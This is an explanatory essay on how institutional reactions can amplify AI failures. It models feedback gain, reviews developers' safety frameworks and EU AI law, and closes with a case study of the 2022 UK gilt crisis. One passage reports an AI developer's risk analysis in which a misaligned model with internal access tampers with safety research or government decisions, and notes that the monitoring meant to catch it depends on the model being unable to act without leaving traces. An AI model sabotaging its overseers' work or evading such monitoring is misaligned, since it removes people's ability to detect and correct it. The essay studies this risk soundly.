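# How institutions can amplify AI failures, and whether risk assessments account for it

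## How a reaction to a failure can enlarge it

An AI risk assessment estimates what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Companies that build AI systems carry out these assessments, usually before release, and several laws now require them. Many of these systems operate inside banks, public agencies, power utilities and other software. When one fails, the people who run those organisations react by overriding it, switching it off, selling assets, disconnecting or phoning for help. These reactions often limit the damage, but sometimes they add to it, and the size of the disaster can then depend as much on the reaction as on the fault.

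Suppose a bank uses an AI model to catch fraud, and a bad update makes the model freeze the accounts of 1,000 innocent customers. Their calls overload the bank's call centre, so customers trying to report real thefts can't get through, and fraud losses rise. The bank's standing policy is to make the model stricter when fraud losses rise. The stricter model stops some thieves, but it also freezes the accounts of another 500 innocent customers, whose calls add to the overload.

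A threat model describes how a system could cause harm, including what starts it, the steps that follow, whom it hurts and how badly. A threat model that stopped at the 1,000 accounts would cover only the first-round effect, the direct harm of the failure. The other 500 accounts are a second-round effect, further harm from reactions to that direct harm. The bank is a dependent institution, an organisation whose normal work relies on an AI system or another automated service. Its policy of tightening the model when losses rise is a response rule, which sets what an institution does when a given signal appears.

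Some people use "threat model" more narrowly. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that the phrase implies an attacker, while many AI risks have none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's definition, which covers only what "threat actors" could do with the technology. The broad sense is the useful one for the bank, where the trouble starts with a software update. Chin also says that the literature on AI risk often neglects second-order effects.

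The invented bank resembles Bank of America in 2020. The *Consent Order* (2022) against the bank, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, concerns prepaid cards that carried unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Over the summer of 2020, cardholders reported a surge of unauthorised transactions. According to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, part of the surge was criminal, with thieves stealing real claimants' identities and others filing false reports. From 28 September, the bank ran the reports through an automated filter. If a report matched any of three indicators, the bank denied the claim and, for most of the following months, froze the account. Cardholders then spent hours a day on the phone. The bank sent many of those in California to the state's employment department, which in August had answered and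 resolved 1% of its incoming calls.

Bank of America neither admitted nor denied the findings. The filter was a short list of rules, and the CFPB does not describe it as AI. The case is good evidence that a reaction to a failure can cause a second round of harm. It is weaker evidence of a loop, because the reports led to the filter and the filter led to phone calls, but the calls did not lead the bank to tighten the filter again. In March 2021 the bank instead let cardholders unlock their cards by proving their identity to the bank itself.

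### Common cause, cascade and feedback

People often confuse three patterns of failure. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a component, supplier or flaw. If five banks buy the same fraud model and a bad update reaches all of them, the harm is about five times what it would be at one bank, but no bank's failure has caused another's. In a cascade, a failure spreads from one part of a system to others. This happens if the update freezes a payroll company's account and its clients' staff then miss their rent. The effects of a cascade may never get back to the part where it started.

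In amplifying feedback, harm prompts a reaction that causes more harm, which prompts more of the same reaction. The Bank of England's *Stress testing of banks* gives an example from lending. Banks under strain lend less to protect themselves, the economy shrinks, borrowers default, and the banks come under more strain.

Real events mix common-cause and cascading failures. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) defines the two separately but warns that a common cause can start a cascade. A cascade can also loop back to the network where it began. *Multilayer Network Science* (2024) describes how this happened in the Italian blackout of September 2003. A power station failed and took down internet nodes, the loss of those nodes caused further failures in the power network, and failures kept passing between the two networks until nothing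 more could fail. For AI, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes the case where one model runs everywhere from the case where different models fail together because they learned from similar data. It also treats AI inside large platforms as a source of feedback loops.

Common causes and feedback loops need different remedies. Adding a second supplier helps against a common cause, but it may do nothing about a loop in which reactions to a failure enlarge it, because both suppliers' customers could follow the same response rule.

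*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from older engineering disasters to AI, observes that assessors often multiply the failure probabilities of individual components, get a tiny number and ignore the risk. Multiplying is only right if the failures are independent. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017) tested this for power lines in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, using 14 years of records from a North American utility with 614 transmission lines. If lines failed independently, at most 0.2% of incidents would begin with two lines going out together, but 8.4% did. More than half of those pairs were adjacent lines, probably because the equipment at a shared substation disconnects both when certain faults occur.

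### Adding up the rounds

Call the direct harm D. The gain, g, is the harm added in one round of the loop divided by the harm in the round before. In the invented bank D is 1,000 accounts and the first reaction added 500, so g is 0.5. If the gain stays at 0.5, those 500 customers' calls lead to 250 more freezes, then 125, and the total T is

T = D + gD + g²D + g³D + ... = D(1 + g + g² + g³ + ...)

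Multiplying every term by g gives the same series without its first term. So T − gT = D, and

T = D/(1 − g)

| Gain g | Total harm when D is 1,000 accounts | Rounds needed to reach 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20,000 | 45 |

The last column counts the original failure as the first round. After ten rounds, a loop with a gain of 0.9 has frozen about 6,500 accounts and a loop with a gain of 0.95 about 8,000. Someone watching would struggle to tell them apart at that point, though the second will eventually freeze twice as many accounts as the first.

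At a gain of exactly 1, every round adds another 1,000 accounts and the total keeps growing. Above 1, each round is bigger than the last. With g at 1.2, the total passes 25,000 after ten rounds, and a bank with a million customers would run out of accounts to freeze in the thirtieth. The formula for the total does not work above 1 (at 1.2 it gives minus 5,000). The total depends instead on whether the loop stops because the accounts run out, the money runs out, or somebody changes the response rule.

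A negative gain means damping, where the reaction reduces the harm. If the bank answers the first calls by unfreezing 500 of the 1,000 accounts, g is −0.5. The formula then gives a total of 667 rather than 500, because the series alternates. Relief makes the bank relax a little, and some of the harm returns. Damping is common, and an assessment that assumed every reaction makes things worse would be wrong as often as one that ignored reactions.

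Treating g as constant is a simplification, because customers give up phoning, staff tire, and managers notice the problem. If the gain changes from round to round, the total becomes D(1 + g₁ + g₁g₂ + ...), and the lesson about values near 1 still holds. Chance also matters, because g is only an average. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) models power failures as a process in which each outage causes a random number of further outages. If the average is below 1, the cascade always ends eventually. When several kinds of component, or many institutions, affect one another, a table of averages replaces the single number. When the average is above 1, according to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020), blackouts fall into two groups by size. Some cascades end early by chance, and the rest take down much of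 the system.

### Gains that people have measured

Dobson and colleagues counted how many line outages followed each earlier one within the same incident. The average was 0.28, which by the formula makes the total about 1.4 times the initial outages. The average was 0.13 in incidents without bad weather and 0.55 in incidents with it. Most incidents (84%) ended at their first stage.

Some of the 0.55 weather figure comes from storms that continue after the first outage. A storm is a common cause that can knock down a second line half an hour after the first, even if the first outage did not contribute to the second. The method still counts them as part of the same incident, because it groups any outage with the previous one if they occur within an hour of each other. Dobson and colleagues say they can't tell how much this affects the figure. Anyone who estimates g from records of AI incidents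 will face the same difficulty, probably with far fewer records than the 10,942 outages in this dataset.

Estimates also come from financial stress tests, which model how institutions would fare in a severe hypothetical scenario. In *Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test*, Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues (2025) took the direct losses from a European scenario and simulated how banks, insurers and investment funds would react, repeating the process until the new losses were close to zero. Direct losses lowered banks' core capital ratio by 2.39 percentage points. The reactions lowered it by another 0.29 points, adding 12% to the direct loss, which corresponds to a gain of roughly 0.1.

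In *Leveraging the network*, an earlier exercise covering 183 European banks from 2008 to 2013, Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues (2015) got a very different result. They found that the later rounds outweighed the first, which would put the gain above 0.5, and concluded that most stress tests of the time might severely underestimate the danger. The two exercises cover different banks and years, but they also include different reactions. Battiston and colleagues let distress spread as soon as a bank loses capital, reasoning that its debts are then worth less to whoever holds them. In the later exercise, distress spreads mainly through defaults, withdrawals from funds and forced sales. Any estimate of g therefore depends partly on which reactions the modeller includes.

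### Why values near 1 are so troublesome

Suppose assessors estimate the direct harm (D) at 1,000 accounts and the gain (g) at 0.9, for a total of 10,000 accounts. If D is really 1,500, the total is 15,000. If D is right but g is really 0.95, the total is 20,000, so a 6% error in the gain changes the total more than a 50% error in the direct harm. When the gain is low, errors in it matter less than errors in the direct harm. If the assessors put g at 0.2 and it is really 0.25, the total rises from 1,250 to 1,333, which is a negligible difference.

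Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, derived the general result for global warming, where the same formula applies because warming alters clouds, ice and water vapour in ways that cause further warming. (They write f for g and use "gain" for the whole multiplier.) A small error in g produces an error in the multiplier about 1/(1 − g)² times as large, which is 4 times when g is 0.5 and 100 times when g is 0.9. Overestimating and underestimating g also have unequal effects. If the bank's true gain had been 0.85, the total would have dropped by 3,300 accounts, whereas the opposite mistake added 10,000. So even if uncertainty about g is symmetrical, the range of outcomes has a long tail of very bad ones.

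In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that AI is a complex system. Such systems, which include markets and insect colonies, have many interacting parts, and their overall behaviour is hard to infer from those parts. They are prone to feedback loops and cascades, and therefore to rare, very large events. One of the paper's AI examples is algorithms that predict house prices and thereby influence the prices they later predict. Kolt and colleagues also object that the European Union AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" largely ignores how harm cascades.

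Part of Kolt and colleagues' case is that when harm spreads quickly, waiting multiplies the damage, while the drawbacks of acting early often only add up. At the bank with a gain of 1.2, stopping the loop after five rounds leaves about 7,400 frozen accounts, and stopping it after ten leaves nearly 26,000. But the argument still rests on analogy. Kolt and colleagues do not estimate the gain of any AI loop, and a system with many interacting parts can have a gain of 0.1.

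### What an assessment would have to contain

An assessment that estimates D clearly accounts for g if it gives a number or a range for it. It could also account for g without using the symbol, either by naming the dependent institutions, stating their response rules and following the harm through at least two rounds, or by giving a reason to think that the reactions damp the harm. A severity figure that stays the same whatever anyone does after the failure would be evidence that the assessment leaves g out, as would a causal diagram with no feedback loops.

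Early evidence suggests that risk assessments leave out how institutions react to failures. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and find that most current AI risk models are static, with one likely attack against one assumed defence. A popular tool, the Bayesian network, is a diagram of causes and probabilities whose standard form doesn't allow loops. Modellers can instead draw the same institution again at each later moment, but they then have many more numbers to estimate. Jackson and colleagues deal with deliberate misuse and loss of control, so they mostly consider the reactions of attackers and defenders. More broadly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that evaluations of individual systems might miss harms that emerge downstream, and *From Linear Risk to Emergent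 Harm* (2025) argues that risk-based regulation only makes sense where feedback is limited.

An assessment can also include g without mentioning it. If assessors base their severity figure on total losses in past disasters, those totals already include the effects of reactions, so the figure they use for D is actually D/(1 − g). That value of g reflects the staffing and response rules institutions had at the time, and it may not hold for a bank that has since replaced its call centre with a chatbot.

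Leaving g out of an assessment amounts to guessing that it is zero. Participants in the workshop doubted that extra detail is worth having when the data are so thin, since it can make a guess look precise. That is a reasonable argument for leaving g out, but a rough range would often be enough. Assessors who are confident that g is between 0 and 0.3 know that the total is at most about 1.4 times D, while those who can't rule out 0.95 know that they can infer very little about the total from D.

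## What developers' and regulators' AI risk assessments count

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test their models for and what they will do if they find them. European law also lists dangers that developers of the most capable models must assess. The reactions these documents cover are mostly those of attackers, rival developers and the developer's own staff. When society's reaction comes up at all, the usual assumption is that people will adapt and the harm will shrink.

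### Google DeepMind: society will adapt

Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capability it would need for each. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls these minimums critical capability levels. Before the first release of a new frontier model, the company tests how close the model is to each level.

For cyberattacks, a model reaches the level when it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale". This could happen, for example, if someone stole a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), stripped out the safeguards and used the model to break into other organisations. Google DeepMind recommends guarding such a model at security level 2+, on a scale adapted from the research organisation RAND. Security at 2+ includes measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google DeepMind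 argues that stricter security would probably not be worth slowing innovation for, because of the potential for "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" after a theft.

This assumption makes g negative. It may well be right, since software companies patch holes after an attack, and each patch protects customers who haven't been attacked yet. But institutions also react to cyberattacks in ways that spread the harm. If an attack on one hospital leads its neighbours to disconnect from a shared records system and turn patients away, those patients crowd into the hospitals that are still running. Reactions like these would make g positive. The framework does not estimate how strong the adaptation would be, who would adapt or how long it would take.

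Google DeepMind uses similar reasoning for harmful manipulation, where a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It recommends the same security level, partly because social defences are viable and partly because the harm would build up slowly. The slow build-up strengthens the argument, since a reaction can only reduce harm that has not yet happened.

In the framework, Google DeepMind is much more pessimistic about adaptation when the stolen model can speed up AI research. It then recommends level 3, because the theft could damage society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it, possibly for a long time. It recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. Google DeepMind also says these research capabilities could worsen several other dangers, including misuse. This is in tension with its advice on cyberattacks,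 which relies on society's ability to adapt but doesn't change if that ability is damaged.

Google DeepMind's assessments may also implicitly include some of g. When the company decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it can consider how often related events have happened and how severe they were, and the losses from those events already include the effects of reactions to them.

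### Anthropic: rivals and its own monitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers catastrophic risks, which it describes as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A small AI failure would qualify if banks and agencies amplified it to that scale. But the policy's minimum list of threats is narrower: chemical and biological weapons of existing types, novel weapons of the same kinds, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research.

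Anthropic considers how rival developers react. It previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. In February 2026, it separated the measures it expects to take regardless of other companies from a more ambitious set that it recommends for the whole industry. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Under the revised policy, if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

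The policy also covers in some detail one amplifying feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI. One condition for Anthropic's research threshold is that progress has reached double its previous rate, with automation a plausible cause, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power triples and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, the effective scale of AI grows 9-fold (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. A developer can therefore quantify a loop that runs inside its own company if it has the data.

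Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 applies the policy to its strongest models at the time, including Model 2, an internal system it does not plan to release. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Misalignment means that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend, for example by pursuing a different goal.

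This threat begins when a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions. It might alter the results of safety research, so that people later trust a dangerous model. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, including one in which a model undermines decisions within major governments. It estimates the expected harm by combining, roughly, the likelihood of each kind of misalignment, the harm it would cause and the chance that nobody stops it.

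For most harm from Anthropic's internal use of its models, the argument that somebody would stop it has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make many attempts to cause harm, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors the model, Anthropic would notice at least one, and it would then probably prevent the damage. This argument does model an institution's reaction, and that reaction reduces the harm. It depends heavily on Anthropic's judgement that its models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without leaving traces. If that judgement is wrong, several of the steps fail together, which would be a common-cause failure among the safeguards.

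However, the institution that reacts in this calculation is Anthropic, not the organisation that depends on the model. A government that discovered an AI system had distorted its decisions might switch the system off, then find that it no longer had enough staff to do the work. The calculation has no separate term for that, so it could only be counted in the figure for harm. Anthropic argues that outside customers' use carries less risk than its own because customers use the models less and with more caution. That is a reason to expect fewer failures among customers, but it does not cover what happens after a failure.

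### OpenAI: persuasion goes out and comes back

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is still in use, tracks three areas of capability that could create new risks of severe harm, including biological and chemical capabilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra.

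The first version of the framework also covered persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it dropped persuasion because the framework focuses on risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion does not. Any assessment needs some entry test like this, because nobody can model everything. But a threat that fails the test is excluded before anyone estimates g, and a test that counts only direct harm will tend to exclude threats that start small and grow.

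Persuasion has since returned in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation as well as for cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2026) describes it as an account of how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and says that the older framework "remains the foundation". Manipulation is probably included because the European rules list it. That suggests regulators can change what developers count, although adding a threat to the list doesn't by itself make an assessment cover how people react to it.

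### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers whose models have "systemic risk". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, divide the Act's definition into three parts. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from a model into the products and services that other companies build on it.

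The third part of the definition covers one way harm can spread. If a thousand products are built on a flawed model, the flaw can appear in all of them. This only slightly weakens Kolt and colleagues' objection that the definition largely leaves out how harm cascades, because it describes harm passing from the model to its users but does not mention how users react or that their reactions could cause more harm.

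The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drew up in 2025, is more detailed. Developers who sign and follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. An appendix names four systemic risks, the same four that appear in OpenAI's newer framework. It also lists characteristics that help make a risk systemic, including high speed, compounding effects and difficulty of reversal. Compounding effects could include everything that g measures. Developers must also consider risks beyond the four, such as those to society as a whole, so they could assess how banks or agencies would react within the Code's terms. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this open-ended search will lead to much in practice, because the Code so clearly concentrates on the four named risks.

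The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, deals more directly with amplification. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess several kinds of systemic risk, such as the spread of illegal content. They must also consider the design of their recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. When users click on a harmful post and share it, a recommender may show it to more people, who click and share in turn. A platform can change the recommender and observe how the spread changes, so the assessment can treat the reaction to the post as a variable. Institutions that use the platform's information, such as newspapers or health services, are harder to include.

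| Document | Threat | Reaction considered | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's framework | Cyberattacks with a stolen model | Society and defenders adapt | Fixed assumption, damping |
| Anthropic's policy | Automated AI research | Rivals continue or hold back | Variable |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | A model tampers with an organisation | Anthropic notices and intervenes | Variable, damping |
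| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Persuasion | None, as the threat is excluded | Absent |
| AI Act definition | A risk spreads from a model into products | None | Absent |
| EU Code of Practice | Four named risks | Compounding effects in general | Variable in principle |
| Digital Services Act | Harmful content spreads | Recommenders amplify it | Variable |

The table contains no estimate of g for a bank, a public agency or a utility. Three entries do treat somebody's reaction as a variable. In all three, the assessing organisation can observe the reaction directly, because it happens among its competitors, on its own platform or among its own staff.

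### Whether the risk lies in the model or the institution

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act is wrong to tie systemic risk to what a single model can do. In finance, they point out, the study of systemic risk concerns how institutions affect one another. They cite the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz, who describes an event that sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. Counting those losses is similar to adding up the losses from each round of a feedback loop, where the later rounds can account for most of the total.

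Which risks count as systemic depends on what it means for a risk to be "specific" to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. If the word refers to whole categories of risk, hardly anything qualifies, since older models can also assist cyberattacks. If it refers to any capability that advanced models have, such as writing text, the requirement excludes almost no risks. On the middle reading, a risk is systemic only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broad reading but conclude that the middle one prevails, because it fits the Code and the European Commission's guidelines better.

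Suppose a bank runs its fraud checks on an older general-purpose model, which wrongly freezes 1,000 accounts. If the bank's reactions have a gain of 0.9, the total grows to 10,000 accounts. If the same thing happens after the bank switches to the newest model, the total is still 10,000. Because the newest model has not increased the risk, the risk is not systemic under the Act, however large it is. A model can also lose its classification when better models overtake it, even if just as many banks still depend on it.

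Hacker and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons for a law to burden only some developers, such as sparing small companies. They think the Act should state those reasons openly and define systemic risk separately from who has to manage it. Their definition has four criteria: the scale of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of the individual harms, irreversibility, and complexity that lets failures spread.

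They also sort systemic risks into four levels by where the risks arise. The first three are the shared models, similar models and large platforms already described. The fourth, a model embedded in an institution such as a government, a police force or a bank, is the closest to the loops discussed here. Their example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime data to suggest where police should go. If past policing was biased, the software sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods. Those officers record more crime there, and the new records can make the next predictions more extreme. The software may be doing exactly what its developer intended, and an assessor who tested the model before release would learn little about how a particular police force will use the predictions.

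Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, makes a broader version of the argument. Most accounts of AI risk focus on accidents and deliberate misuse, and Kilian thinks they neglect structural risks, which come from the way AI interacts with incentives, power and trust in society. These risks can begin with social conditions, as when competition pushes a company to release an unsafe model, or with an AI system, as when social media algorithms change what people believe. Kilian gives "deleterious feedback loops" their own category because they can escalate dangerously. In one example, organisations let AI make decisions, the results become data for later decisions, and over time people consider fewer alternatives.

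Kilian acknowledges that each kind of cause can set off the others. This makes his categories hard for an assessor to use, because an assessor needs to know where to start counting. His historical examples also tend to concern rivalry. He notes that all sides considered unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable before the First World War, and then one side's use of it drew in the others. This is closer to the race between developers, which Anthropic's policy already discusses, than to a bank tightening its fraud filter.

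Both papers make a good case that model-centred assessments can miss institutional loops. Neither measures a loop, so they don't show how often the omission matters. The gain in a predictive policing system, for example, might be 0.9 or 0.1, and would depend on how much the police force trusted the software and how often it was retrained.

### Threat models that do include reactions

Some papers do consider the role of institutions. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) includes a mechanism in which a crisis leads organisations to delegate more authority to AI agents, but it does not model how this delegation might amplify the crisis. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a path from a local failure to a global catastrophe in which the failure spreads, feedback follows and coordination breaks down.

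Sienicki and Sienicki assign no numbers to these stages. They require separate evidence that an AI system can fail, that the failure will spread, and that nobody will be able to stop it. They also note that people can often adapt after a severe disruption. The same standard of evidence would be useful in a model of a bank or a utility. An assessor who adds a feedback loop to a diagram still has to show that the institution would follow the response rule, that following it would cause further harm, and that this harm would trigger the rule again.

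### Whose job it is to model reactions

The best argument for the developers is that they can test only what they control. Google DeepMind can measure how well a model finds flaws in software, but it can't run an experiment on a hospital, and the hospital may not know in advance what it would do after an attack. Anthropic makes the related point that no single company in its industry can guarantee that the others will behave safely. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that divided responsibility is part of what makes a risk systemic. When failures cascade across connected infrastructure, so many organisations contribute that the usual ways of holding one of them accountable stop working.

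This argument holds for the details of response rules, because a developer can't reasonably be expected to know the loss limit at which each of its customers sells assets or shuts down a service. The argument is weaker when a developer has already assumed how others will react. Google DeepMind relies on social adaptation to justify lighter security than it would otherwise recommend, so it is reasonable to ask the company for some evidence that the adaptation would happen, even if the evidence has to come from outside the company.

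Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to OpenAI, agreeing that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but arguing that the developer is still responsible. At the highest level in OpenAI's first framework, a model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Mowshowitz argues that society couldn't cope with such a model even if it had warning and tried to prepare. Society can dampen a failure only if someone is able to react, and the model could also persuade the officials and journalists who would normally respond to a manipulation campaign. Relying on society is more reasonable for weaker models, but developers still need to notice when a model is no longer weak.

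A second defence is that developers can set their thresholds low, which leaves room for consequences they haven't modelled. Google DeepMind introduced a lower tier in April 2026 for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". The idea is sound, and it is possible to work out how much amplification a given margin would cover. Suppose a developer acts as soon as the direct harm could reach 1/k of the most harm it would tolerate. The total stays within the limit as long as

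1/(1 − g) ≤ k, or g ≤ 1 − 1/k

A margin of 2 covers gains up to 0.5, and a margin of 10 covers gains up to 0.9. No margin covers a gain of 1 or more unless something else stops the loop.

Google DeepMind attaches no numbers to "significant" and "severe", so nobody can calculate what gain its lower tier would cover. That tier exists for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misalignment, but so far not for cyberattacks or manipulation, the two areas where the company relies on society to limit the damage. The thresholds also measure dangerous capabilities, and a bank's fraud model can freeze the wrong accounts without having any.

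The third defence is that other authorities already have this job. Financial regulators have studied how losses spread between institutions for decades, and central banks have begun to examine AI in financial markets. EU law defines systemic risk in finance as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. Power and telecommunications regulators know far more about their networks than any AI company does. This defence is persuasive when a loop stays within one sector. For example, if banks respond to a faulty model by selling the same bonds, a financial regulator is much better placed than the developer to estimate the result.

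It works less well when a loop spans sectors. Bank of America sent many of its blocked cardholders to a state employment department that was already failing to answer its phones. A supervisor concerned with the bank's solvency would have had little reason to model the department's phone lines, and the department had no control over the bank's filter. An AI developer may supply banks, agencies and utilities, so one bad update could set off reactions in all of them, while a different regulator oversees each.

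Regulators can also rely too readily on one another. When a large online platform incorporates an AI model, the AI Act presumes that the platform's assessment under the Digital Services Act is sufficient, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues report that a later Commission proposal would reinforce this arrangement, which they argue can work only if somebody assesses the model and the platform together. A chatbot's error rate and a search engine's tendency to spread popular answers might each be tolerable alone, but a search engine that spreads the chatbot's errors to millions of people poses a different risk. They therefore propose a "reciprocal" analysis, in which the platform reconsiders its risks in light of the AI, the developer reconsiders the AI's risks in light of the platform, and both look for risks that arise only from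 the combination.

The same approach would suit a bank or a benefits agency. The developer knows how its model tends to fail, roughly how long repairs take and how many customers would be affected at once. The bank knows what its staff would do if the model froze the wrong accounts, or can ask them. A regulator can combine the answers of many banks, as the Bank of England has done for financial markets, and see whether the banks' combined reactions would make things worse. The developer can finish its risk assessment without consulting the bank, and the European rules it follows do not clearly require it to do so.

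## Forced selling in the UK government bond market, 2022

Financial regulators had studied how losses spread for decades, but they were not prepared for the feedback loop that hit the market for British government bonds in September 2022. Funds that invested for pension schemes sold bonds because prices were falling, their sales pushed prices down further, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds. This was not an AI failure, but regulators hold records of almost every trade, so researchers could later estimate how much of the fall in prices came from the funds' sales.

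### Why pension schemes borrowed to buy bonds

The British government borrows by selling bonds called gilts. A conventional gilt pays fixed sums on fixed dates, so its yield, the return a buyer earns, rises when its price falls. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *What caused the LDI crisis?*, estimate that a 20-year gilt loses about 20% of its price when its yield rises by 100 basis points (one percentage point).

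A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement, and the cost of that promise depends on interest rates. If inflation is 2% a year, a scheme that must pay £100 in today's money 40 years from now needs £67.70 today if it can earn 3% a year, but the full £100 if it can earn only 2%. Schemes buy long-dated gilts as protection because a fall in interest rates that makes pensions more expensive also makes the gilts more valuable.

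Many pension schemes also had less money than they needed to pay the pensions they had promised, so they wanted shares and other assets that might grow faster. Liability-driven investment (LDI) let them hold these assets as well as gilts. A scheme puts some of its money into an LDI fund, which borrows more and spends the total on gilts. In an example from Pinter and colleagues, a scheme with £100 puts £30 into a fund and keeps the other £70 elsewhere. The fund borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. Its equity (assets minus debts) is £30, so its leverage (the ratio of assets to equity) is 5.

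Lenders protect themselves with collateral, which they can keep if the borrower doesn't pay. LDI funds borrowed mostly through repo, in which a fund sells gilts to a bank and agrees to buy them back later. When gilts lose value, the bank asks for more collateral.

If gilts fall by 20%, the fund in the example has £120 of gilts and £120 of debt, so its equity is gone. The scheme still has its £70, and higher yields have reduced the present value of the pensions it owes. But the lender has a claim only on the fund. Unless the scheme sends cash in time, the fund has to sell gilts.

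### From 23 to 28 September

On Friday 23 September, the government announced a package of spending and tax measures that the press soon called the mini-budget. Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described the following days in a letter to Parliament. Long-term yields rose by 30 basis points on the Friday, and the 30-year yield rose by about 50 more on the Monday. LDI managers warned the Bank that if conditions kept worsening they would have to sell large quantities of long-term gilts. The Bank took this to mean at least £50 billion of extra sales in a short time, in a market that usually traded £12 billion a day.

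Yields dropped on Tuesday morning, then climbed 67 basis points by the evening. Several managers told the Bank that some of their funds would probably soon owe more than they owned and have to start winding up the next day. The banks that had lent to those funds would then probably have sold the gilts they held as collateral.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2022) reports that the 30-year yield rose by 140 basis points over four days, more than twice the previous record since 2000. Each rise cut the value of the funds' gilts, and lenders called for more collateral. Funds that couldn't raise cash quickly enough sold gilts, which raised yields again.

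Between 23 September and 14 October, LDI funds sold about £23 billion of gilts and pension schemes sold another £14 billion. Over the same period, lenders and trading partners called for more than £70 billion of collateral. The funds and schemes therefore met roughly half of the calls from cash and sales of other assets, which weakened the loop of falling prices and forced sales. According to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis*, three firms accounted for 70% of the LDI sector's sales.

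At 11 am on Wednesday 28 September, the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts until 14 October. The 30-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day, although the Bank did not start buying until 3 pm. Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Financial stability buy/sell tools*, report that the Bank initially offered to buy up to £65 billion and bought £19.3 billion, all of which it had sold by 12 January 2023. The Bank chose purchases over loans because the funds needed to reduce their debts. The offer also weakened the loop directly, because a fund's sales lower the price less when a large buyer is waiting.

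### How much of the fall came from forced selling

Gilt prices fell both because investors were reacting to the mini-budget and because LDI funds were selling. Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker's *Fire sales of safe assets* (2024) separates the two effects by comparing gilts of similar maturity that traded in the same hour. The mini-budget should have affected such gilts about equally, but LDI funds held much more of some than of others at the start of September. By 27 September, the gilts that LDI funds held heavily were an estimated 6.87% cheaper than they would otherwise have been. The gap had closed by the end of October, which fits a shortage of cash better than the possibility that the sellers knew something about those gilts that other investors did not.

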